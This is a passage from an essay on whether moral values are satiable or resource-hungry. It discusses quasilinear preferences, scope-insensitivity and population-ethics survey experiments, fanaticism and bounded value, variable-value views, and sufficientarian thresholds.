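A *positional good* is worth having because other people have less of it. Forethought imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Someone who wants the largest share could be fully satisfied if only one star's resources existed and they owned most of them. Doubling everyone's resources would not benefit them, so their returns to total resources are flat. They would still compete for every galaxy, so a satiation point doesn't capture this preference.

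Other wants depend on the total amount of something. An altruist may care about the thousandth stranger as much as the first, and an ideologue may want as many people as possible to live by one creed. Someone can have several of these wants along with an ordinary taste for comfort, and then what matters is how they divide their money.

The simplest model is *quasilinear* preferences, in which one want is linear and the others have diminishing returns, as with the galaxy collector described earlier. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which each person's utility is

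u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is spending on simulated copies of oneself, and g is total spending on something that everyone values a little, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. The next dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400. If 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally, each has $10,000, so each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. A single owner of the whole $100 trillion would also spend $400 on basics and the rest on copies.

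In that example, the shared good gets nothing as long as people spend separately, although its returns are also linear, because a dollar spent on copies is worth five billion times as much to the spender as a dollar spent on the shared good. So as people get richer, their spending shifts towards wants with slowly diminishing returns, but among wants whose returns don't diminish at all, it goes to the strongest.

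A linear want also means that someone should be classified as resource-hungry, however modest their basic needs. With $10,000, the person in the example gets 20 units of utility from basics and 240 from copies. With $100 trillion, they still get 20 from basics but 2.5 trillion from copies.

It also makes them surprisingly willing to gamble. They would accept a coin flip between doubling their $10,000 and being left with $400, because the flip has an average utility of 265 and keeping the money has a utility of 260. Very few people would take that bet today, so most people either have no linear want or have one so weak that it would dominate only at much greater wealth.

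The shift can be slow if no want is strictly linear. Suppose that someone gives away 6% of what they spend, and that their returns have an η of 1.26 for comforts and 1 for giving. Giving would reach half of their spending only after their total spending had risen about 74,000-fold.

People may not give away a larger share of their resources as they get richer. Forethought notes that people today behave more as if they set aside fixed shares for themselves and for others, whatever each dollar achieves. When they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they rarely move money from their own consumption to giving. This pattern would arise if returns to both kinds of spending diminished at the same logarithmic rate, or if a selfish part and an altruistic part of each person bargained over the budget. Someone like this who now gives away 6% of their salary would also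 give away 6% of a galaxy if they owned one.

The estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of their income is consistent with all of these models. They may still have comforts to buy, they may divide their income among their wants in fixed shares, or their strongest linear want may be something other than charity, such as control of a company. The figure is also rough, because it assumes their wealth earns 5% a year. At 3% the share would be about 10%, and at 7% it would be between 4% and 5%. Much of the other 94% stays invested rather than being spent on comforts, and could go to anything later.

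It would be more informative to know how the share of wealth that people give away changes with wealth. If wealth satisfied people's desire for comforts but not their altruistic desires, richer people should give away a larger proportion of what they have. Forethought reports very little correlation today between wealth and the proportion people give, and says the correlation may even be negative within rich countries.

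## What people think about larger populations and longer futures

Surveys of income and happiness don't show whether people think that a future with a trillion good lives would be much better than one with a billion. If most people see little difference, ordinary morality may be almost satisfied by one inhabited planet. The argument for that conclusion goes as follows:

1. As more lives are at stake, people's valuations rise less and less, and eventually go flat.
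2. They stay flat when people think carefully.
3. So people's moral values are satiable.

The conclusion also depends on people's answers revealing what they value. Someone who cares equally about every life might still give flat answers, because huge numbers are hard to picture or because they doubt that paying more would save more lives.

### Paying to save birds

*Scope insensitivity* is the tendency to neglect the size of a problem when judging how much it matters. The best-known example comes from *contingent valuation*, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a survey method for estimating how much people value public goods simply for existing. Economists use the method to work out, for example, how much a polluter should pay for killing wildlife.

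Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people in two shopping malls how much they would pay to prevent accidental deaths among migratory waterfowl. People offered roughly the same amount whether they were asked about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Taken at face value, their answers imply that they placed almost no value on saving another 198,000 birds.

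People may also have pictured one dying bird and offered an amount that matched their feelings about it. They may have been paying for the *warm glow* of having helped, which a modest gift can provide. Some may have doubted that any programme could save 200,000 birds. Budgets matter too, since someone who offers $50 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $5,000 for 200,000 to value each bird equally. But a limited budget explains only why payments rise less than proportionally. It doesn't explain why they would fail to rise at all, since most people who can spare $50 could spare $60.

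The answers could also have been reasonable, because even 200,000 birds were less than 2% of the total population. Someone who cared about the species surviving rather than about each bird had little reason to pay more for the larger number.

The economist Richard Carson, a leading defender of contingent valuation, has argued that well-designed surveys usually find that people will pay more for a larger amount of a good. The bird study appeared in a conference volume that Exxon sponsored after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, a paper Carson wrote with colleagues, traces much of the criticism of the method to that volume.

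Even if Carson is right, passing a scope test requires only that payments rise detectably. If people paid 20% more for a hundred times as many birds, they would be sensitive to scope, but their payments would still be almost flat. Willingness to pay is therefore poor evidence about the shape of people's moral values, whichever side is right about survey design.

### Choosing between populations

People spend nothing when they judge which of two futures is better, so budgets and warm glow shouldn't affect their answers. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments that asked Americans to make such judgments.

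In one study, 789 people compared two civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size, one ten times as large as the other. About half imagined that everyone in both was happy, and the rest that everyone was unhappy. Then all the participants considered civilisations whose inhabitants had neutral lives, neither good nor bad overall. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. The table shows the average answers.

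| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Suppose that a stronger preference reflects a larger difference in value. On a linear view, the preference for more happy people should grow from the first choice to the last, because the first adds 9,000 lives and the last adds 9 billion. On a logarithmic view, it should stay the same, because each tenfold increase adds equal value. On a bounded view, it should fall towards 4, the point of no preference, but never below it. It fell below 4 in the last choice, so on average people preferred one billion happy people to ten billion.

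When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, participants gave a median answer of 1.5 million, about a 5,000th of the world's population. If that is what they value, their curve turns downwards long before the Earth is full, rather than just flattening. But the instructions didn't say whether other people lived elsewhere, so participants may have assumed that they did.

Another possible explanation is that people like civilisations that are neither tiny nor huge. From the smallest pair to the largest, the average fell by 1.41 points for happy civilisations and by 1.17 for neutral ones. Neutral lives add no happiness, so most of the fall probably has nothing to do with the value of extra happiness. Caviola and colleagues told participants that neither civilisation had any problem with overpopulation or scarce resources, and excluded those who didn't accept this. Several participants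 still mentioned overcrowding in their comments.

The preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose, but this may reflect the general dislike of huge populations rather than greater concern about larger amounts of suffering. Relative to the neutral answers, the effect of unhappiness shrank from 1.61 to 1.16 points as the populations grew, and the effect of happiness shrank from 0.47 to 0.23. This comparison is crude, because the neutral averages combine both groups and a seven-point scale leaves little room for strong preferences to grow. Still, it weakens the case that people's concern flattens only for happiness.

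In another experiment, 369 people rated the effect of adding a single person to a world, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant that the world was no better or worse. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.64 if the world was empty and 4.74 if it already held 10 billion neutral people. Adding an extremely unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14. Both newcomers mattered less in the full world, as one would expect if people judge partly by averages or proportions. But averages alone don't explain the ratings. People still thought that the happy newcomer improved the full world, even though one more person in 10 billion changes the average by only about a hundred-millionth of a point on the study's happiness scale of −100 to 100.

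### Whether flat answers survive reflection

Caviola and colleagues also asked people to choose between 1,000 people at 100 on the happiness scale and a larger population at 50. They told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers favoured the larger population, the averages were:

| Larger population | Gut reaction | Reflection | Its total happiness compared with the smaller population's |
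|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 50 times |
| 1 million | 2.87 | 3.49 | 500 times |
| 1 billion | 2.91 | 3.55 | 500,000 times |

Reflection made people more favourable to the larger population, but hardly more sensitive to its size. As that population grew ten thousandfold, preferences shifted by 0.20 points among people who followed their gut and by 0.27 among those who reflected. Both groups still preferred the 1,000 happier people to a billion less happy ones.

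This gives some support to the claim that people still give flat answers after reflection, but an instruction to think hard is a weak test. Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 of the 622 participants from the main analysis because they misunderstood the happiness scale. In another experiment, participants compared 4,000 people at happiness level 60 with 6,000 people at level 40, and only 47% recognised that the two populations had equal total happiness. Difficulty with arithmetic can't fully explain the preference for the smaller, happier population, though, because people who answered every check question correctly also preferred it.

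Some answers would be hard for anyone to accept as a considered moral view. In one experiment, participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 (maximal suffering) and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the 1,000 at −100, even after thinking hard. The additional people raise the average, though they suffer almost as much. But when Caviola and colleagues asked about the principle in general terms, participants said it was bad to create such people. The researchers concluded that people find it intuitive to focus on averages without being fully aware of the implications.

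The wording of a question can matter even more. In one experiment, participants said on average that about three-quarters of people would have to be happy, and the rest unhappy, for a world to be better than no world, a ratio of about three to one. In a preliminary study, the researchers instead asked when participants would push a button to create a new world, and the average answer was roughly 100 to one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. The centre takes this as a sign that people might be just as demanding about settling other planets. But part of the difference may come from participants feeling responsible for pushing the button, in which case the higher ratio reflects what they are willing to do more than how good they think the new world would be.

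The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess these experiments. David Reinstein, who summarised their evaluations, called the work a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

### How bad extinction would be

People's views about extinction might reveal how much they value a long future. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

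Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. They asked those participants who had ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The table shows the share who chose the second difference.

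| What participants read | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder of humanity's long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| The future will be long and very good | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws attention to them. Simply reminding UK participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct doubled the share who saw a greater difference between near-extinction and extinction than between no catastrophe and near-extinction. Among 28 people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause, 86% gave that answer without any reminder.

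So most people's first answers leave out something they consider relevant once they think of it. But that doesn't show that they value the future linearly. In the version with a very good future, the population recovers to its original size after the catastrophe, and other planets aren't mentioned. Someone who thought that one happy Earth was almost the best possible outcome could easily find extinction uniquely bad. On a linear view, the second difference would be far greater, since even the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom calls a conservative estimate are over a million times the number of people alive today. Participants were asked only which difference was greater, not by how much, so their answers can't distinguish between the two views.

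Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the US and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In one US sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

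Coleman and colleagues also asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the top priority. The median answer was 20%. When participants first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million, the median for extinction fell to 9.5%. Comparing the two disasters made people more sensitive to scale, but far less than proportionally. At today's population, a 20% chance of extinction means 1.6 billion expected deaths. If priority depended only on expected deaths, that would be the threshold, and even the certain loss of the city would fall far short of it.

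Thinking about the city did not change how much priority people gave to preventing extinction over other issues. A 10- to 15-minute course on *expected value*, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its value, did not change it either. After the course, 85% of participants answered at least two of three practice problems correctly, but their median threshold for making extinction prevention the top priority was 20%, compared with 22% without the course.

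Their values may be satiable, which would explain why learning to calculate made no difference. But they may also have doubted that anything would work. In one sample, 92% thought that humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk, but Coleman and colleagues note that people could believe this and still doubt that anyone can identify effective measures. Others may put present suffering first. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad, and someone could care about this without thinking that the loss would be a billion times worse if humanity would otherwise have settled a billion planets.

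### Satiable values or a mistake about numbers

If flat answers are mistakes, people's considered values may be less satiable than their answers suggest. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and intuition is a problem for the theory or for the intuition. One argument against the intuition is that a good life matters as much to the ten-billionth person living one as to the tenth. MacAskill suggests that the gap between today's world and common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best achievable futures. If so, people who are content with common-sense utopia may not have imagined those better futures.

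The experiments give this reading some support. Reflection moved people towards judging by totals, and people who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But correcting people's mistakes about numbers might lead them to a view in which value grows with a square root or stops at a ceiling, rather than a linear one. Caviola and colleagues also say that their results don't show that judging by totals is more rational.

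A better experiment would remove the crowding. Researchers could ask participants how good it would be to create each of ten happy civilisations of a billion people, all too far apart ever to meet. If participants valued the tenth as much as the first, their preference for one billion people over ten billion in a single civilisation would probably reflect worries about size. If they valued the tenth much less because the other nine existed, that would be better evidence of satiable values. The researchers could then point out any conflicts between participants' answers and let them revise whichever they liked. Someone whose values really are satiable should keep the answers that give little value to additional people or civilisations.

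Gambles would provide a more direct test, because value functions are defined by preferences between them. Imagine choosing between filling an empty region of space with 10 billion happy people for certain and tossing a coin to decide between a larger happy population and nobody. On a linear view, the gamble is better if the larger population is more than 20 billion. Someone who would refuse the gamble however large that population was must think that 10 billion happy people have at least half the value that any number could have. They might refuse only because they can't imagine trillions of people. In that case, learning that other happy civilisations exist, forever out of reach, shouldn't change how much they want the 10 billion, whereas it should if their values are satiable.

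## Moral views that put a ceiling on value

A refusal to stake 10 billion happy lives on any coin toss may come from a failure of imagination. But there is also an argument that value must have a ceiling:

1. One prospect is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted average value is higher.
2. If so, and if value has no ceiling, then for any guaranteed future and any probability, however small, some possible future is so good that this probability of it, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the guarantee.
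3. A tiny chance of a vast future is not better than a guaranteed excellent one.
4. So value has a ceiling.

The second premise follows from arithmetic. If the probability is one in a trillion, the gamble is worth taking when the future it offers is more than a trillion times as good as the guaranteed one, and without a ceiling on value there is always such a future. Accepting a gamble at any probability, however small, if the possible future is good enough is called fanaticism. It is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because each particular future stops being worth the gamble once its probability is low enough.

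The third premise rests on intuitions about cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is nearly 10¹⁷ times better. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on priorities for the long-term future, common sense favours the guarantee even if the chance is 0.1%, however good the near-best future is. Refusing the gamble at those odds shows only that common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the greatest possible value, so the ceiling could still be far above that utopia's value.

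Physics limits how fanatical a linear view can be in practice. If a common-sense utopia uses one star and 10²² stars are within reach, a linear view will never prefer a gamble with odds longer than one in 10²² to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. But that limit disappears for anyone who gives even a tiny probability to being wrong about the physics.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

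Every swap looks like a bargain, yet the whole series looks like a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of risky prospects must have at least one of these features:

- **Recklessness**, their name for fanaticism.
- **Timidity**, which means that a tiny fall in the probability of a payoff sometimes outweighs any increase in its size.
- **Non-transitivity**, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

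If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always find a prize good enough to make the next swap an improvement. A finite number of swaps can lower the probability of winning from certainty to any level he likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. A theory that ranks prospects by expected value is timid exactly when it puts a ceiling on value.

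Gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes provide another reason for a ceiling. The *St Petersburg gamble* pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible payment adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, and the gamble is better than any amount it could pay. Suppose two people each hold a separate ticket for such a gamble. The two tickets are equally good before anyone plays, but whatever the first ticket pays, its owner would then rather have the other, unplayed ticket.

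Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories face a similar problem even if they don't rank prospects by averages. Fanatics would also have to prefer any chance of an infinite good to a guarantee of any finite good. A ceiling on value solves the St Petersburg problem. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,024 units, for example, the gamble is worth 11 units.

### Avoiding fanaticism without a ceiling

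One could instead reject the first premise and rank prospects in a way that gives less weight to long shots. Ordinary risk aversion isn't enough, because if the usefulness of prizes has no limit, a large enough prize makes up for any small probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which replaces each probability with a weight that reflects the person's attitude to risk, isn't enough either, because a large enough prize makes up for even a very small weight.

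Ignoring tiny probabilities works after some repairs. In the version that Beckstead and Thomas consider most defensible, the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, each with a total probability below some threshold, are used only to break ties. This gives strange results near the threshold, where a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above it, of creating one life.

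But the possibility of such a theory weakens the argument for a ceiling, because someone who ignores tiny probabilities can turn down every long-shot gamble and still think two good galaxies are twice as good as one.

### What a ceiling costs

A ceiling on value requires extreme caution when a lot of good is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two coin tosses. One gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years already bring a person close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, so the first toss is better.

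A ceiling also violates separability. If many good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe might already be near its ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

A view that puts a ceiling on value can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that the past was equally good, but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the historians are right, the world is already near the ceiling and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas helping a few people adds much more if the past was horrible. So an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false.

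### Average utilitarianism

Other philosophers have been drawn to ceilings as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which follows from total utilitarianism. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total wellbeing of one trillion. More than 100 trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.01 each, whose lives are barely worth living, would have a higher total, so total utilitarianism ranks the larger population as better.

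Average utilitarianism avoids this, because an average of 0.01 is lower than an average of 100 however many people there are. It also has a ceiling, the wellbeing of the best possible life. But it implies that adding a good life can make the world worse. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, give the example of adding a professor from a rich country, who has a very good life, to a world with one inhabitant. On the average view, this makes the world worse if the inhabitant is even slightly happier than the professor.

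Whether average utilitarianism is satiable depends on who counts towards the average. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, with neutral lives on average, and that all future lives are equally good. Average welfare reaches 90% of the level of those future lives once another 900 billion people have lived. Common-sense utopia, with 100 billion inhabitants at a time, would get there in nine generations. But if the average also includes every animal and every inhabitant of other galaxies, all of humanity's descendants may barely change it. Value then rises in proportion to the number of people added, as Tarsney and Thomas showed for large background populations.

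### Variable-value views

Hurka's principles, on which an additional person is worth less in a larger population, were an early attempt to combine the attractions of the total and the average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng investigated a similar view in 1989. Many of these *variable-value views* fit the formula

W = w̄ × f(N),

where w̄ is average wellbeing, N is the number of people who ever live, and f rises more and more slowly. In a small population, another good life is worth nearly as much as it is to a total utilitarian. In a large one, the average matters most.

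Spears and Stefánsson asked how fast f can flatten if adding the professor must never make the world worse. They assumed a long and prosperous future in which people are, on average, γ times as well off as the professor, so adding the professor lowers the average. If f(N) = N^α, α must be at least 1 − 1/γ to meet this condition. That is 0.67 if people are on average three times as well off as the professor, and 0.8 if they are five times as well off.

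At 0.67, a population of about 32 million people with a wellbeing of 0.1 is better than one of 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 100. Someone who rejects total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion would be unlikely to accept that trade. Other forms of f give similar results. If γ is 10 and the future holds 10 trillion people, 10 trillion poor lives are better than 10 billion lives nearly ten times as good.

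Under the same condition, if humanity settles the stars, these views reach satiation only with a large share of the available resources. With f(N) = N^α, the best amount of resources per person doesn't depend on the total stock R, so value rises with R^α. The satiation point is 85% of all stars if α is 0.67 and 88% if it is 0.8.

This f has no ceiling, but choosing one that does makes little difference. Suppose the full reachable universe holds N people who are on average twice as well off as the professor. If adding the professor doesn't make the outcome worse, the slope of f at N must be at least half of f(N)/N. Because f flattens as it rises, it can't reach 90% of f(N) until the population is at least 80% of N.

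A defender could avoid this problem by accepting that, in such a future, adding a life as good as the professor's would make the world worse. If humanity stays on one planet, the condition limits f only up to that planet's population, and f may flatten soon afterwards.

### A ceiling on the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the most natural ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably far larger than the part we can see and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Anything humanity does would then change the total only a little, and over such a small change any smooth value curve is almost straight.

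Suppose that the value of the universe is G/(G+1), where G is the amount of good in it, measured in stars put to their best use. If other civilisations have already put 10³⁰ stars to good use, adding our 10²² raises G by one part in 100 million. The last star we settle then adds the same value as the first, to within two parts in 100 million. Our returns are therefore almost a straight line, as on the linear view, with the same satiation point.

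Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion that such views are linear for all practical purposes holds only for someone who is almost perfectly certain that those other civilisations exist. If we are alone, the first star raises the value of the universe from 0 to 0.5. If we aren't, all 10²² stars together raise it by about 10⁻³⁸. So even a one-in-a-billion chance that we are alone accounts for nearly all the value that humanity could expect to add, and the curve flattens after a few stars. This is the historians' conspiracy theory on a larger scale. Someone whose moral view puts a low ceiling on the value of the universe should act as if we were alone, even if they think that very unlikely.

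### A ceiling on the difference we make

A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that our civilisation makes. Other civilisations then have no effect on how good it is to settle another star. If the ceiling is low enough that we could nearly reach it with one star's resources, the view is satiable.

The drawback is that an option can rank higher than another even though it is worse for the universe. Suppose a distant civilisation flourishes on either 100 planets or none, with equal probability, depending on a fact we don't know. We can choose a steady plan or a risky one, and the same fact determines whether the risky plan works.

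| | If the fact is true | If the fact is false |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing planets elsewhere | 100 | 0 |
| Added by the steady plan | 100 | 100 |
| Added by the risky plan | 0 | 210 |
| Total with the steady plan | 200 | 100 |
| Total with the risky plan | 100 | 210 |

The steady plan gives the universe an even chance of 100 or 200 flourishing planets, and the risky plan gives it an even chance of 100 or 210. The risky plan *stochastically dominates* the steady one, which means its chance of reaching any given total is at least as high, and for some totals higher. Anyone who cares only about how much flourishing there is should therefore choose the risky plan.

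If the value of adding d planets is d/(d+1), the steady plan is worth 0.99 for certain and the risky plan is worth 0.50 on average, so the steady plan is better.

*Better difference-making views* proposes, among other repairs, sorting the outcomes before comparing them. If we do nothing, the universe will have either 0 or 100 flourishing planets. We then compare each plan's worse outcome with 0 and its better outcome with 100. The steady plan adds 100 in both comparisons, while the risky plan adds 100 in the first and 110 in the second, so the risky plan wins. This repair works here but gives up the original idea, since the risky plan would not actually make a difference of 110 in either case.

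### Adding up the good and the bad

Views that put a low ceiling on the difference we make can also differ in how they combine goods and bads. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling to the result. *Separate aggregation* applies one limit to the goods and another to the bads, and then adds the two values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that contains 5 units of good and nothing bad. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(x+1) and x units of bad are worth −x/(x+1). Under joint aggregation, the first future has 9 net units and is worth 0.9, while the second is worth 0.83, so the first is better. Under separate aggregation, the first is worth 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and the second is still worth 0.83, so the second is better.

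The gap becomes enormous at larger scales. In the table below, one unit is a star's worth of resources.

| Future | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 5 good, none bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10²² stars, all good | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10²² stars, 1 of them bad | almost 1 | just under 0.5 |
| 10²² stars, 9 of them bad | almost 1 | 0.1 |

Under separate aggregation, one bad star in 10²² does so much damage because the value of the good stars has already reached its limit and can't compensate for it. The same share of today's global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

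Expansion can even do harm. Suppose common-sense utopia can't eliminate all suffering, and one part in 10¹² of its resources goes to bad ends. A single such world loses almost no value. But if people copied it around all 10²² stars, the bad parts would add up to 10¹⁰ stars' worth, and the whole would be barely better than extinction. The best number of stars to settle would be a million. One could soften this by first weighing each person's pains against their joys, so that only lives that are bad overall count as bads. Even then, about one star's worth of bad lives would greatly reduce the value of the whole.

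Joint aggregation avoids this sensitivity but creates another, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call *scale-tipping*. If a million galaxies of good things exactly balance a million galaxies of bad things, the future is as good as extinction. Under joint aggregation, adding a common-sense utopia around one more star, among about 10¹⁸, would make that future mostly-great. On a linear view, the extra star also makes the future better than extinction, but it changes the value by only 10⁻²².

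### How bad a future can get

It is much harder to believe in a limit to how bad things can be. Suppose the choice is between the certainty of a solar system full of people in agony and a gamble between a painless end and ten times as much agony. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds it plausible that the gamble is better only if the chance of the larger agony is below 10%, which means that ten times the agony is ten times as bad. If there were a floor, and the world were already close to it, adding any amount of agony would make it almost no worse. Under separate aggregation, even a small good could make up for the added agony.

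Without a floor, though, a low ceiling implies that even a tiny chance of a terrible future could make human survival worse than extinction, under either kind of aggregation. If one star is enough to get close to the ceiling, filling all 10²² stars with agony would be about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be worse than extinction if the chance of that outcome were much above one in 10²². Views that count only suffering imply something similar more directly, but someone could reach this conclusion while believing that happy lives are good.

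A ceiling therefore makes a view satiable only if the ceiling is low and applies either to the difference we make or to a universe that may otherwise be empty. To be easygoing, the view must also subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct morality is unlikely to belong to this class of views, because the class is too narrow and its implications are too strange. Their argument is weak evidence about how many people hold such a view, since someone who is content with common-sense utopia has probably never considered a million galaxies of agony balanced against a million galaxies of joy.

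## Sufficiency and other threshold-shaped values

Common-sense utopia satisfies many people because nobody in it lacks anything important. *Sufficientarianism*, a theory of fair distribution, starts from the same thought, that each person should have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed it in 1987 as an alternative to economic equality, arguing that if everyone had enough money, it wouldn't matter morally that some people had more than others. Some versions of the theory have a threshold-shaped curve, as this argument suggests, but others don't.

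### The positive and negative theses

In a 2007 article, the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims, which she restates in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024). The *positive thesis* is that it matters that people have enough to avoid deprivation. The *negative thesis* is that, once they do, principles of distribution such as equality or priority for the worse off don't apply. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concluded that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them.

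Liam Shields later proposed replacing the negative thesis with a weaker claim, which Timmer (2021) calls the *shift thesis*. On this view, the reasons for giving people further benefits change once they have enough. Those reasons may still weaken as people get better off, but at a different rate than before.

The best-known argument for a threshold is an objection to prioritarianism. Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) describes ten people at a welfare level of 1 and 15,000 people at 98, where 101 is the highest possible level. If a one-unit gain counts for 100 from level 1, 99 from level 2, and so on down to 1, then raising the ten badly off people to 51 is worth 37,750. Giving each of the others a chocolate, which raises them from 98 to 99, is worth 45,000. Steeper weights don't solve the problem, because enough chocolates would still outweigh helping the ten.

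Crisp bases his solution on compassion. An impartial observer who imagined herself in everyone's place would feel special concern for the badly off, and that concern would end once someone had a sufficiently good life. Below the threshold, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, and any nontrivial benefit there takes absolute priority over any benefit above it. If the threshold is 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp thought this less implausible than it seems. In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight finds such priority excessive and suggests weighing sufficiency against other goals.

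Both theses allow value to keep growing. Crisp thought it plausible to maximise total welfare above the threshold, and the value of the future would then keep rising with resources after everyone had escaped deprivation. He also gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, so no benefit above it, however large, can make up for even a tiny chance of a loss below it. This breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which means that no single value function can represent his view.

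The shift thesis is also compatible with resource-hungry values. Suppose that one star's resources give everyone enough, and that each further star adds a hundredth as much value as the first. Value still grows linearly after the first star, so the satiation point is still 90% of all stars. The curve is threshold-shaped only if benefits above the threshold add little or nothing in total. Knight attributes a threshold-shaped version to Lasse Nielsen, who places the threshold where nobody can become any better off in the respects that matter for justice. Casal's example of a hungry stranger has the same structure, since someone who has eaten enough gets no nutritional benefit from more food.

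### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

Let w be a person's welfare and L the threshold. A *headcount* is the number of people for whom w is at least L. Chambers and Ye, in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023), derive a sufficientarian ranking from three conditions, including separability, and point out that it leads naturally to counting the people who reach the threshold. A *shortfall measure* instead adds up L − w for everyone below the threshold, and a smaller total is better. Squaring each shortfall first gives more weight to severe deprivation.

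Suppose that the threshold is 10 and that Ada, Ben and Cleo have welfare levels of 2, 9 and 15.

| Option | Ada | Ben | Cleo | People with enough | Total shortfall | Total of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 9 | 15 | 1 | 9 | 65 |
| Give Ben 1 unit | 2 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| Give Ada 6 units | 8 | 9 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Move 1 unit from Ada to Ben | 1 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 9 | 81 |

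On a headcount, giving Ben one unit is better than giving Ada six, and even taking a unit from Ada to give to Ben is an improvement, because helping Ada counts only if it lifts her all the way to 10. Critics call this inverted priority, because it abandons the people who are worst off in favour of those just below the threshold. The transfer from Ada to Ben doesn't worsen the plain shortfall total, only the squared one.

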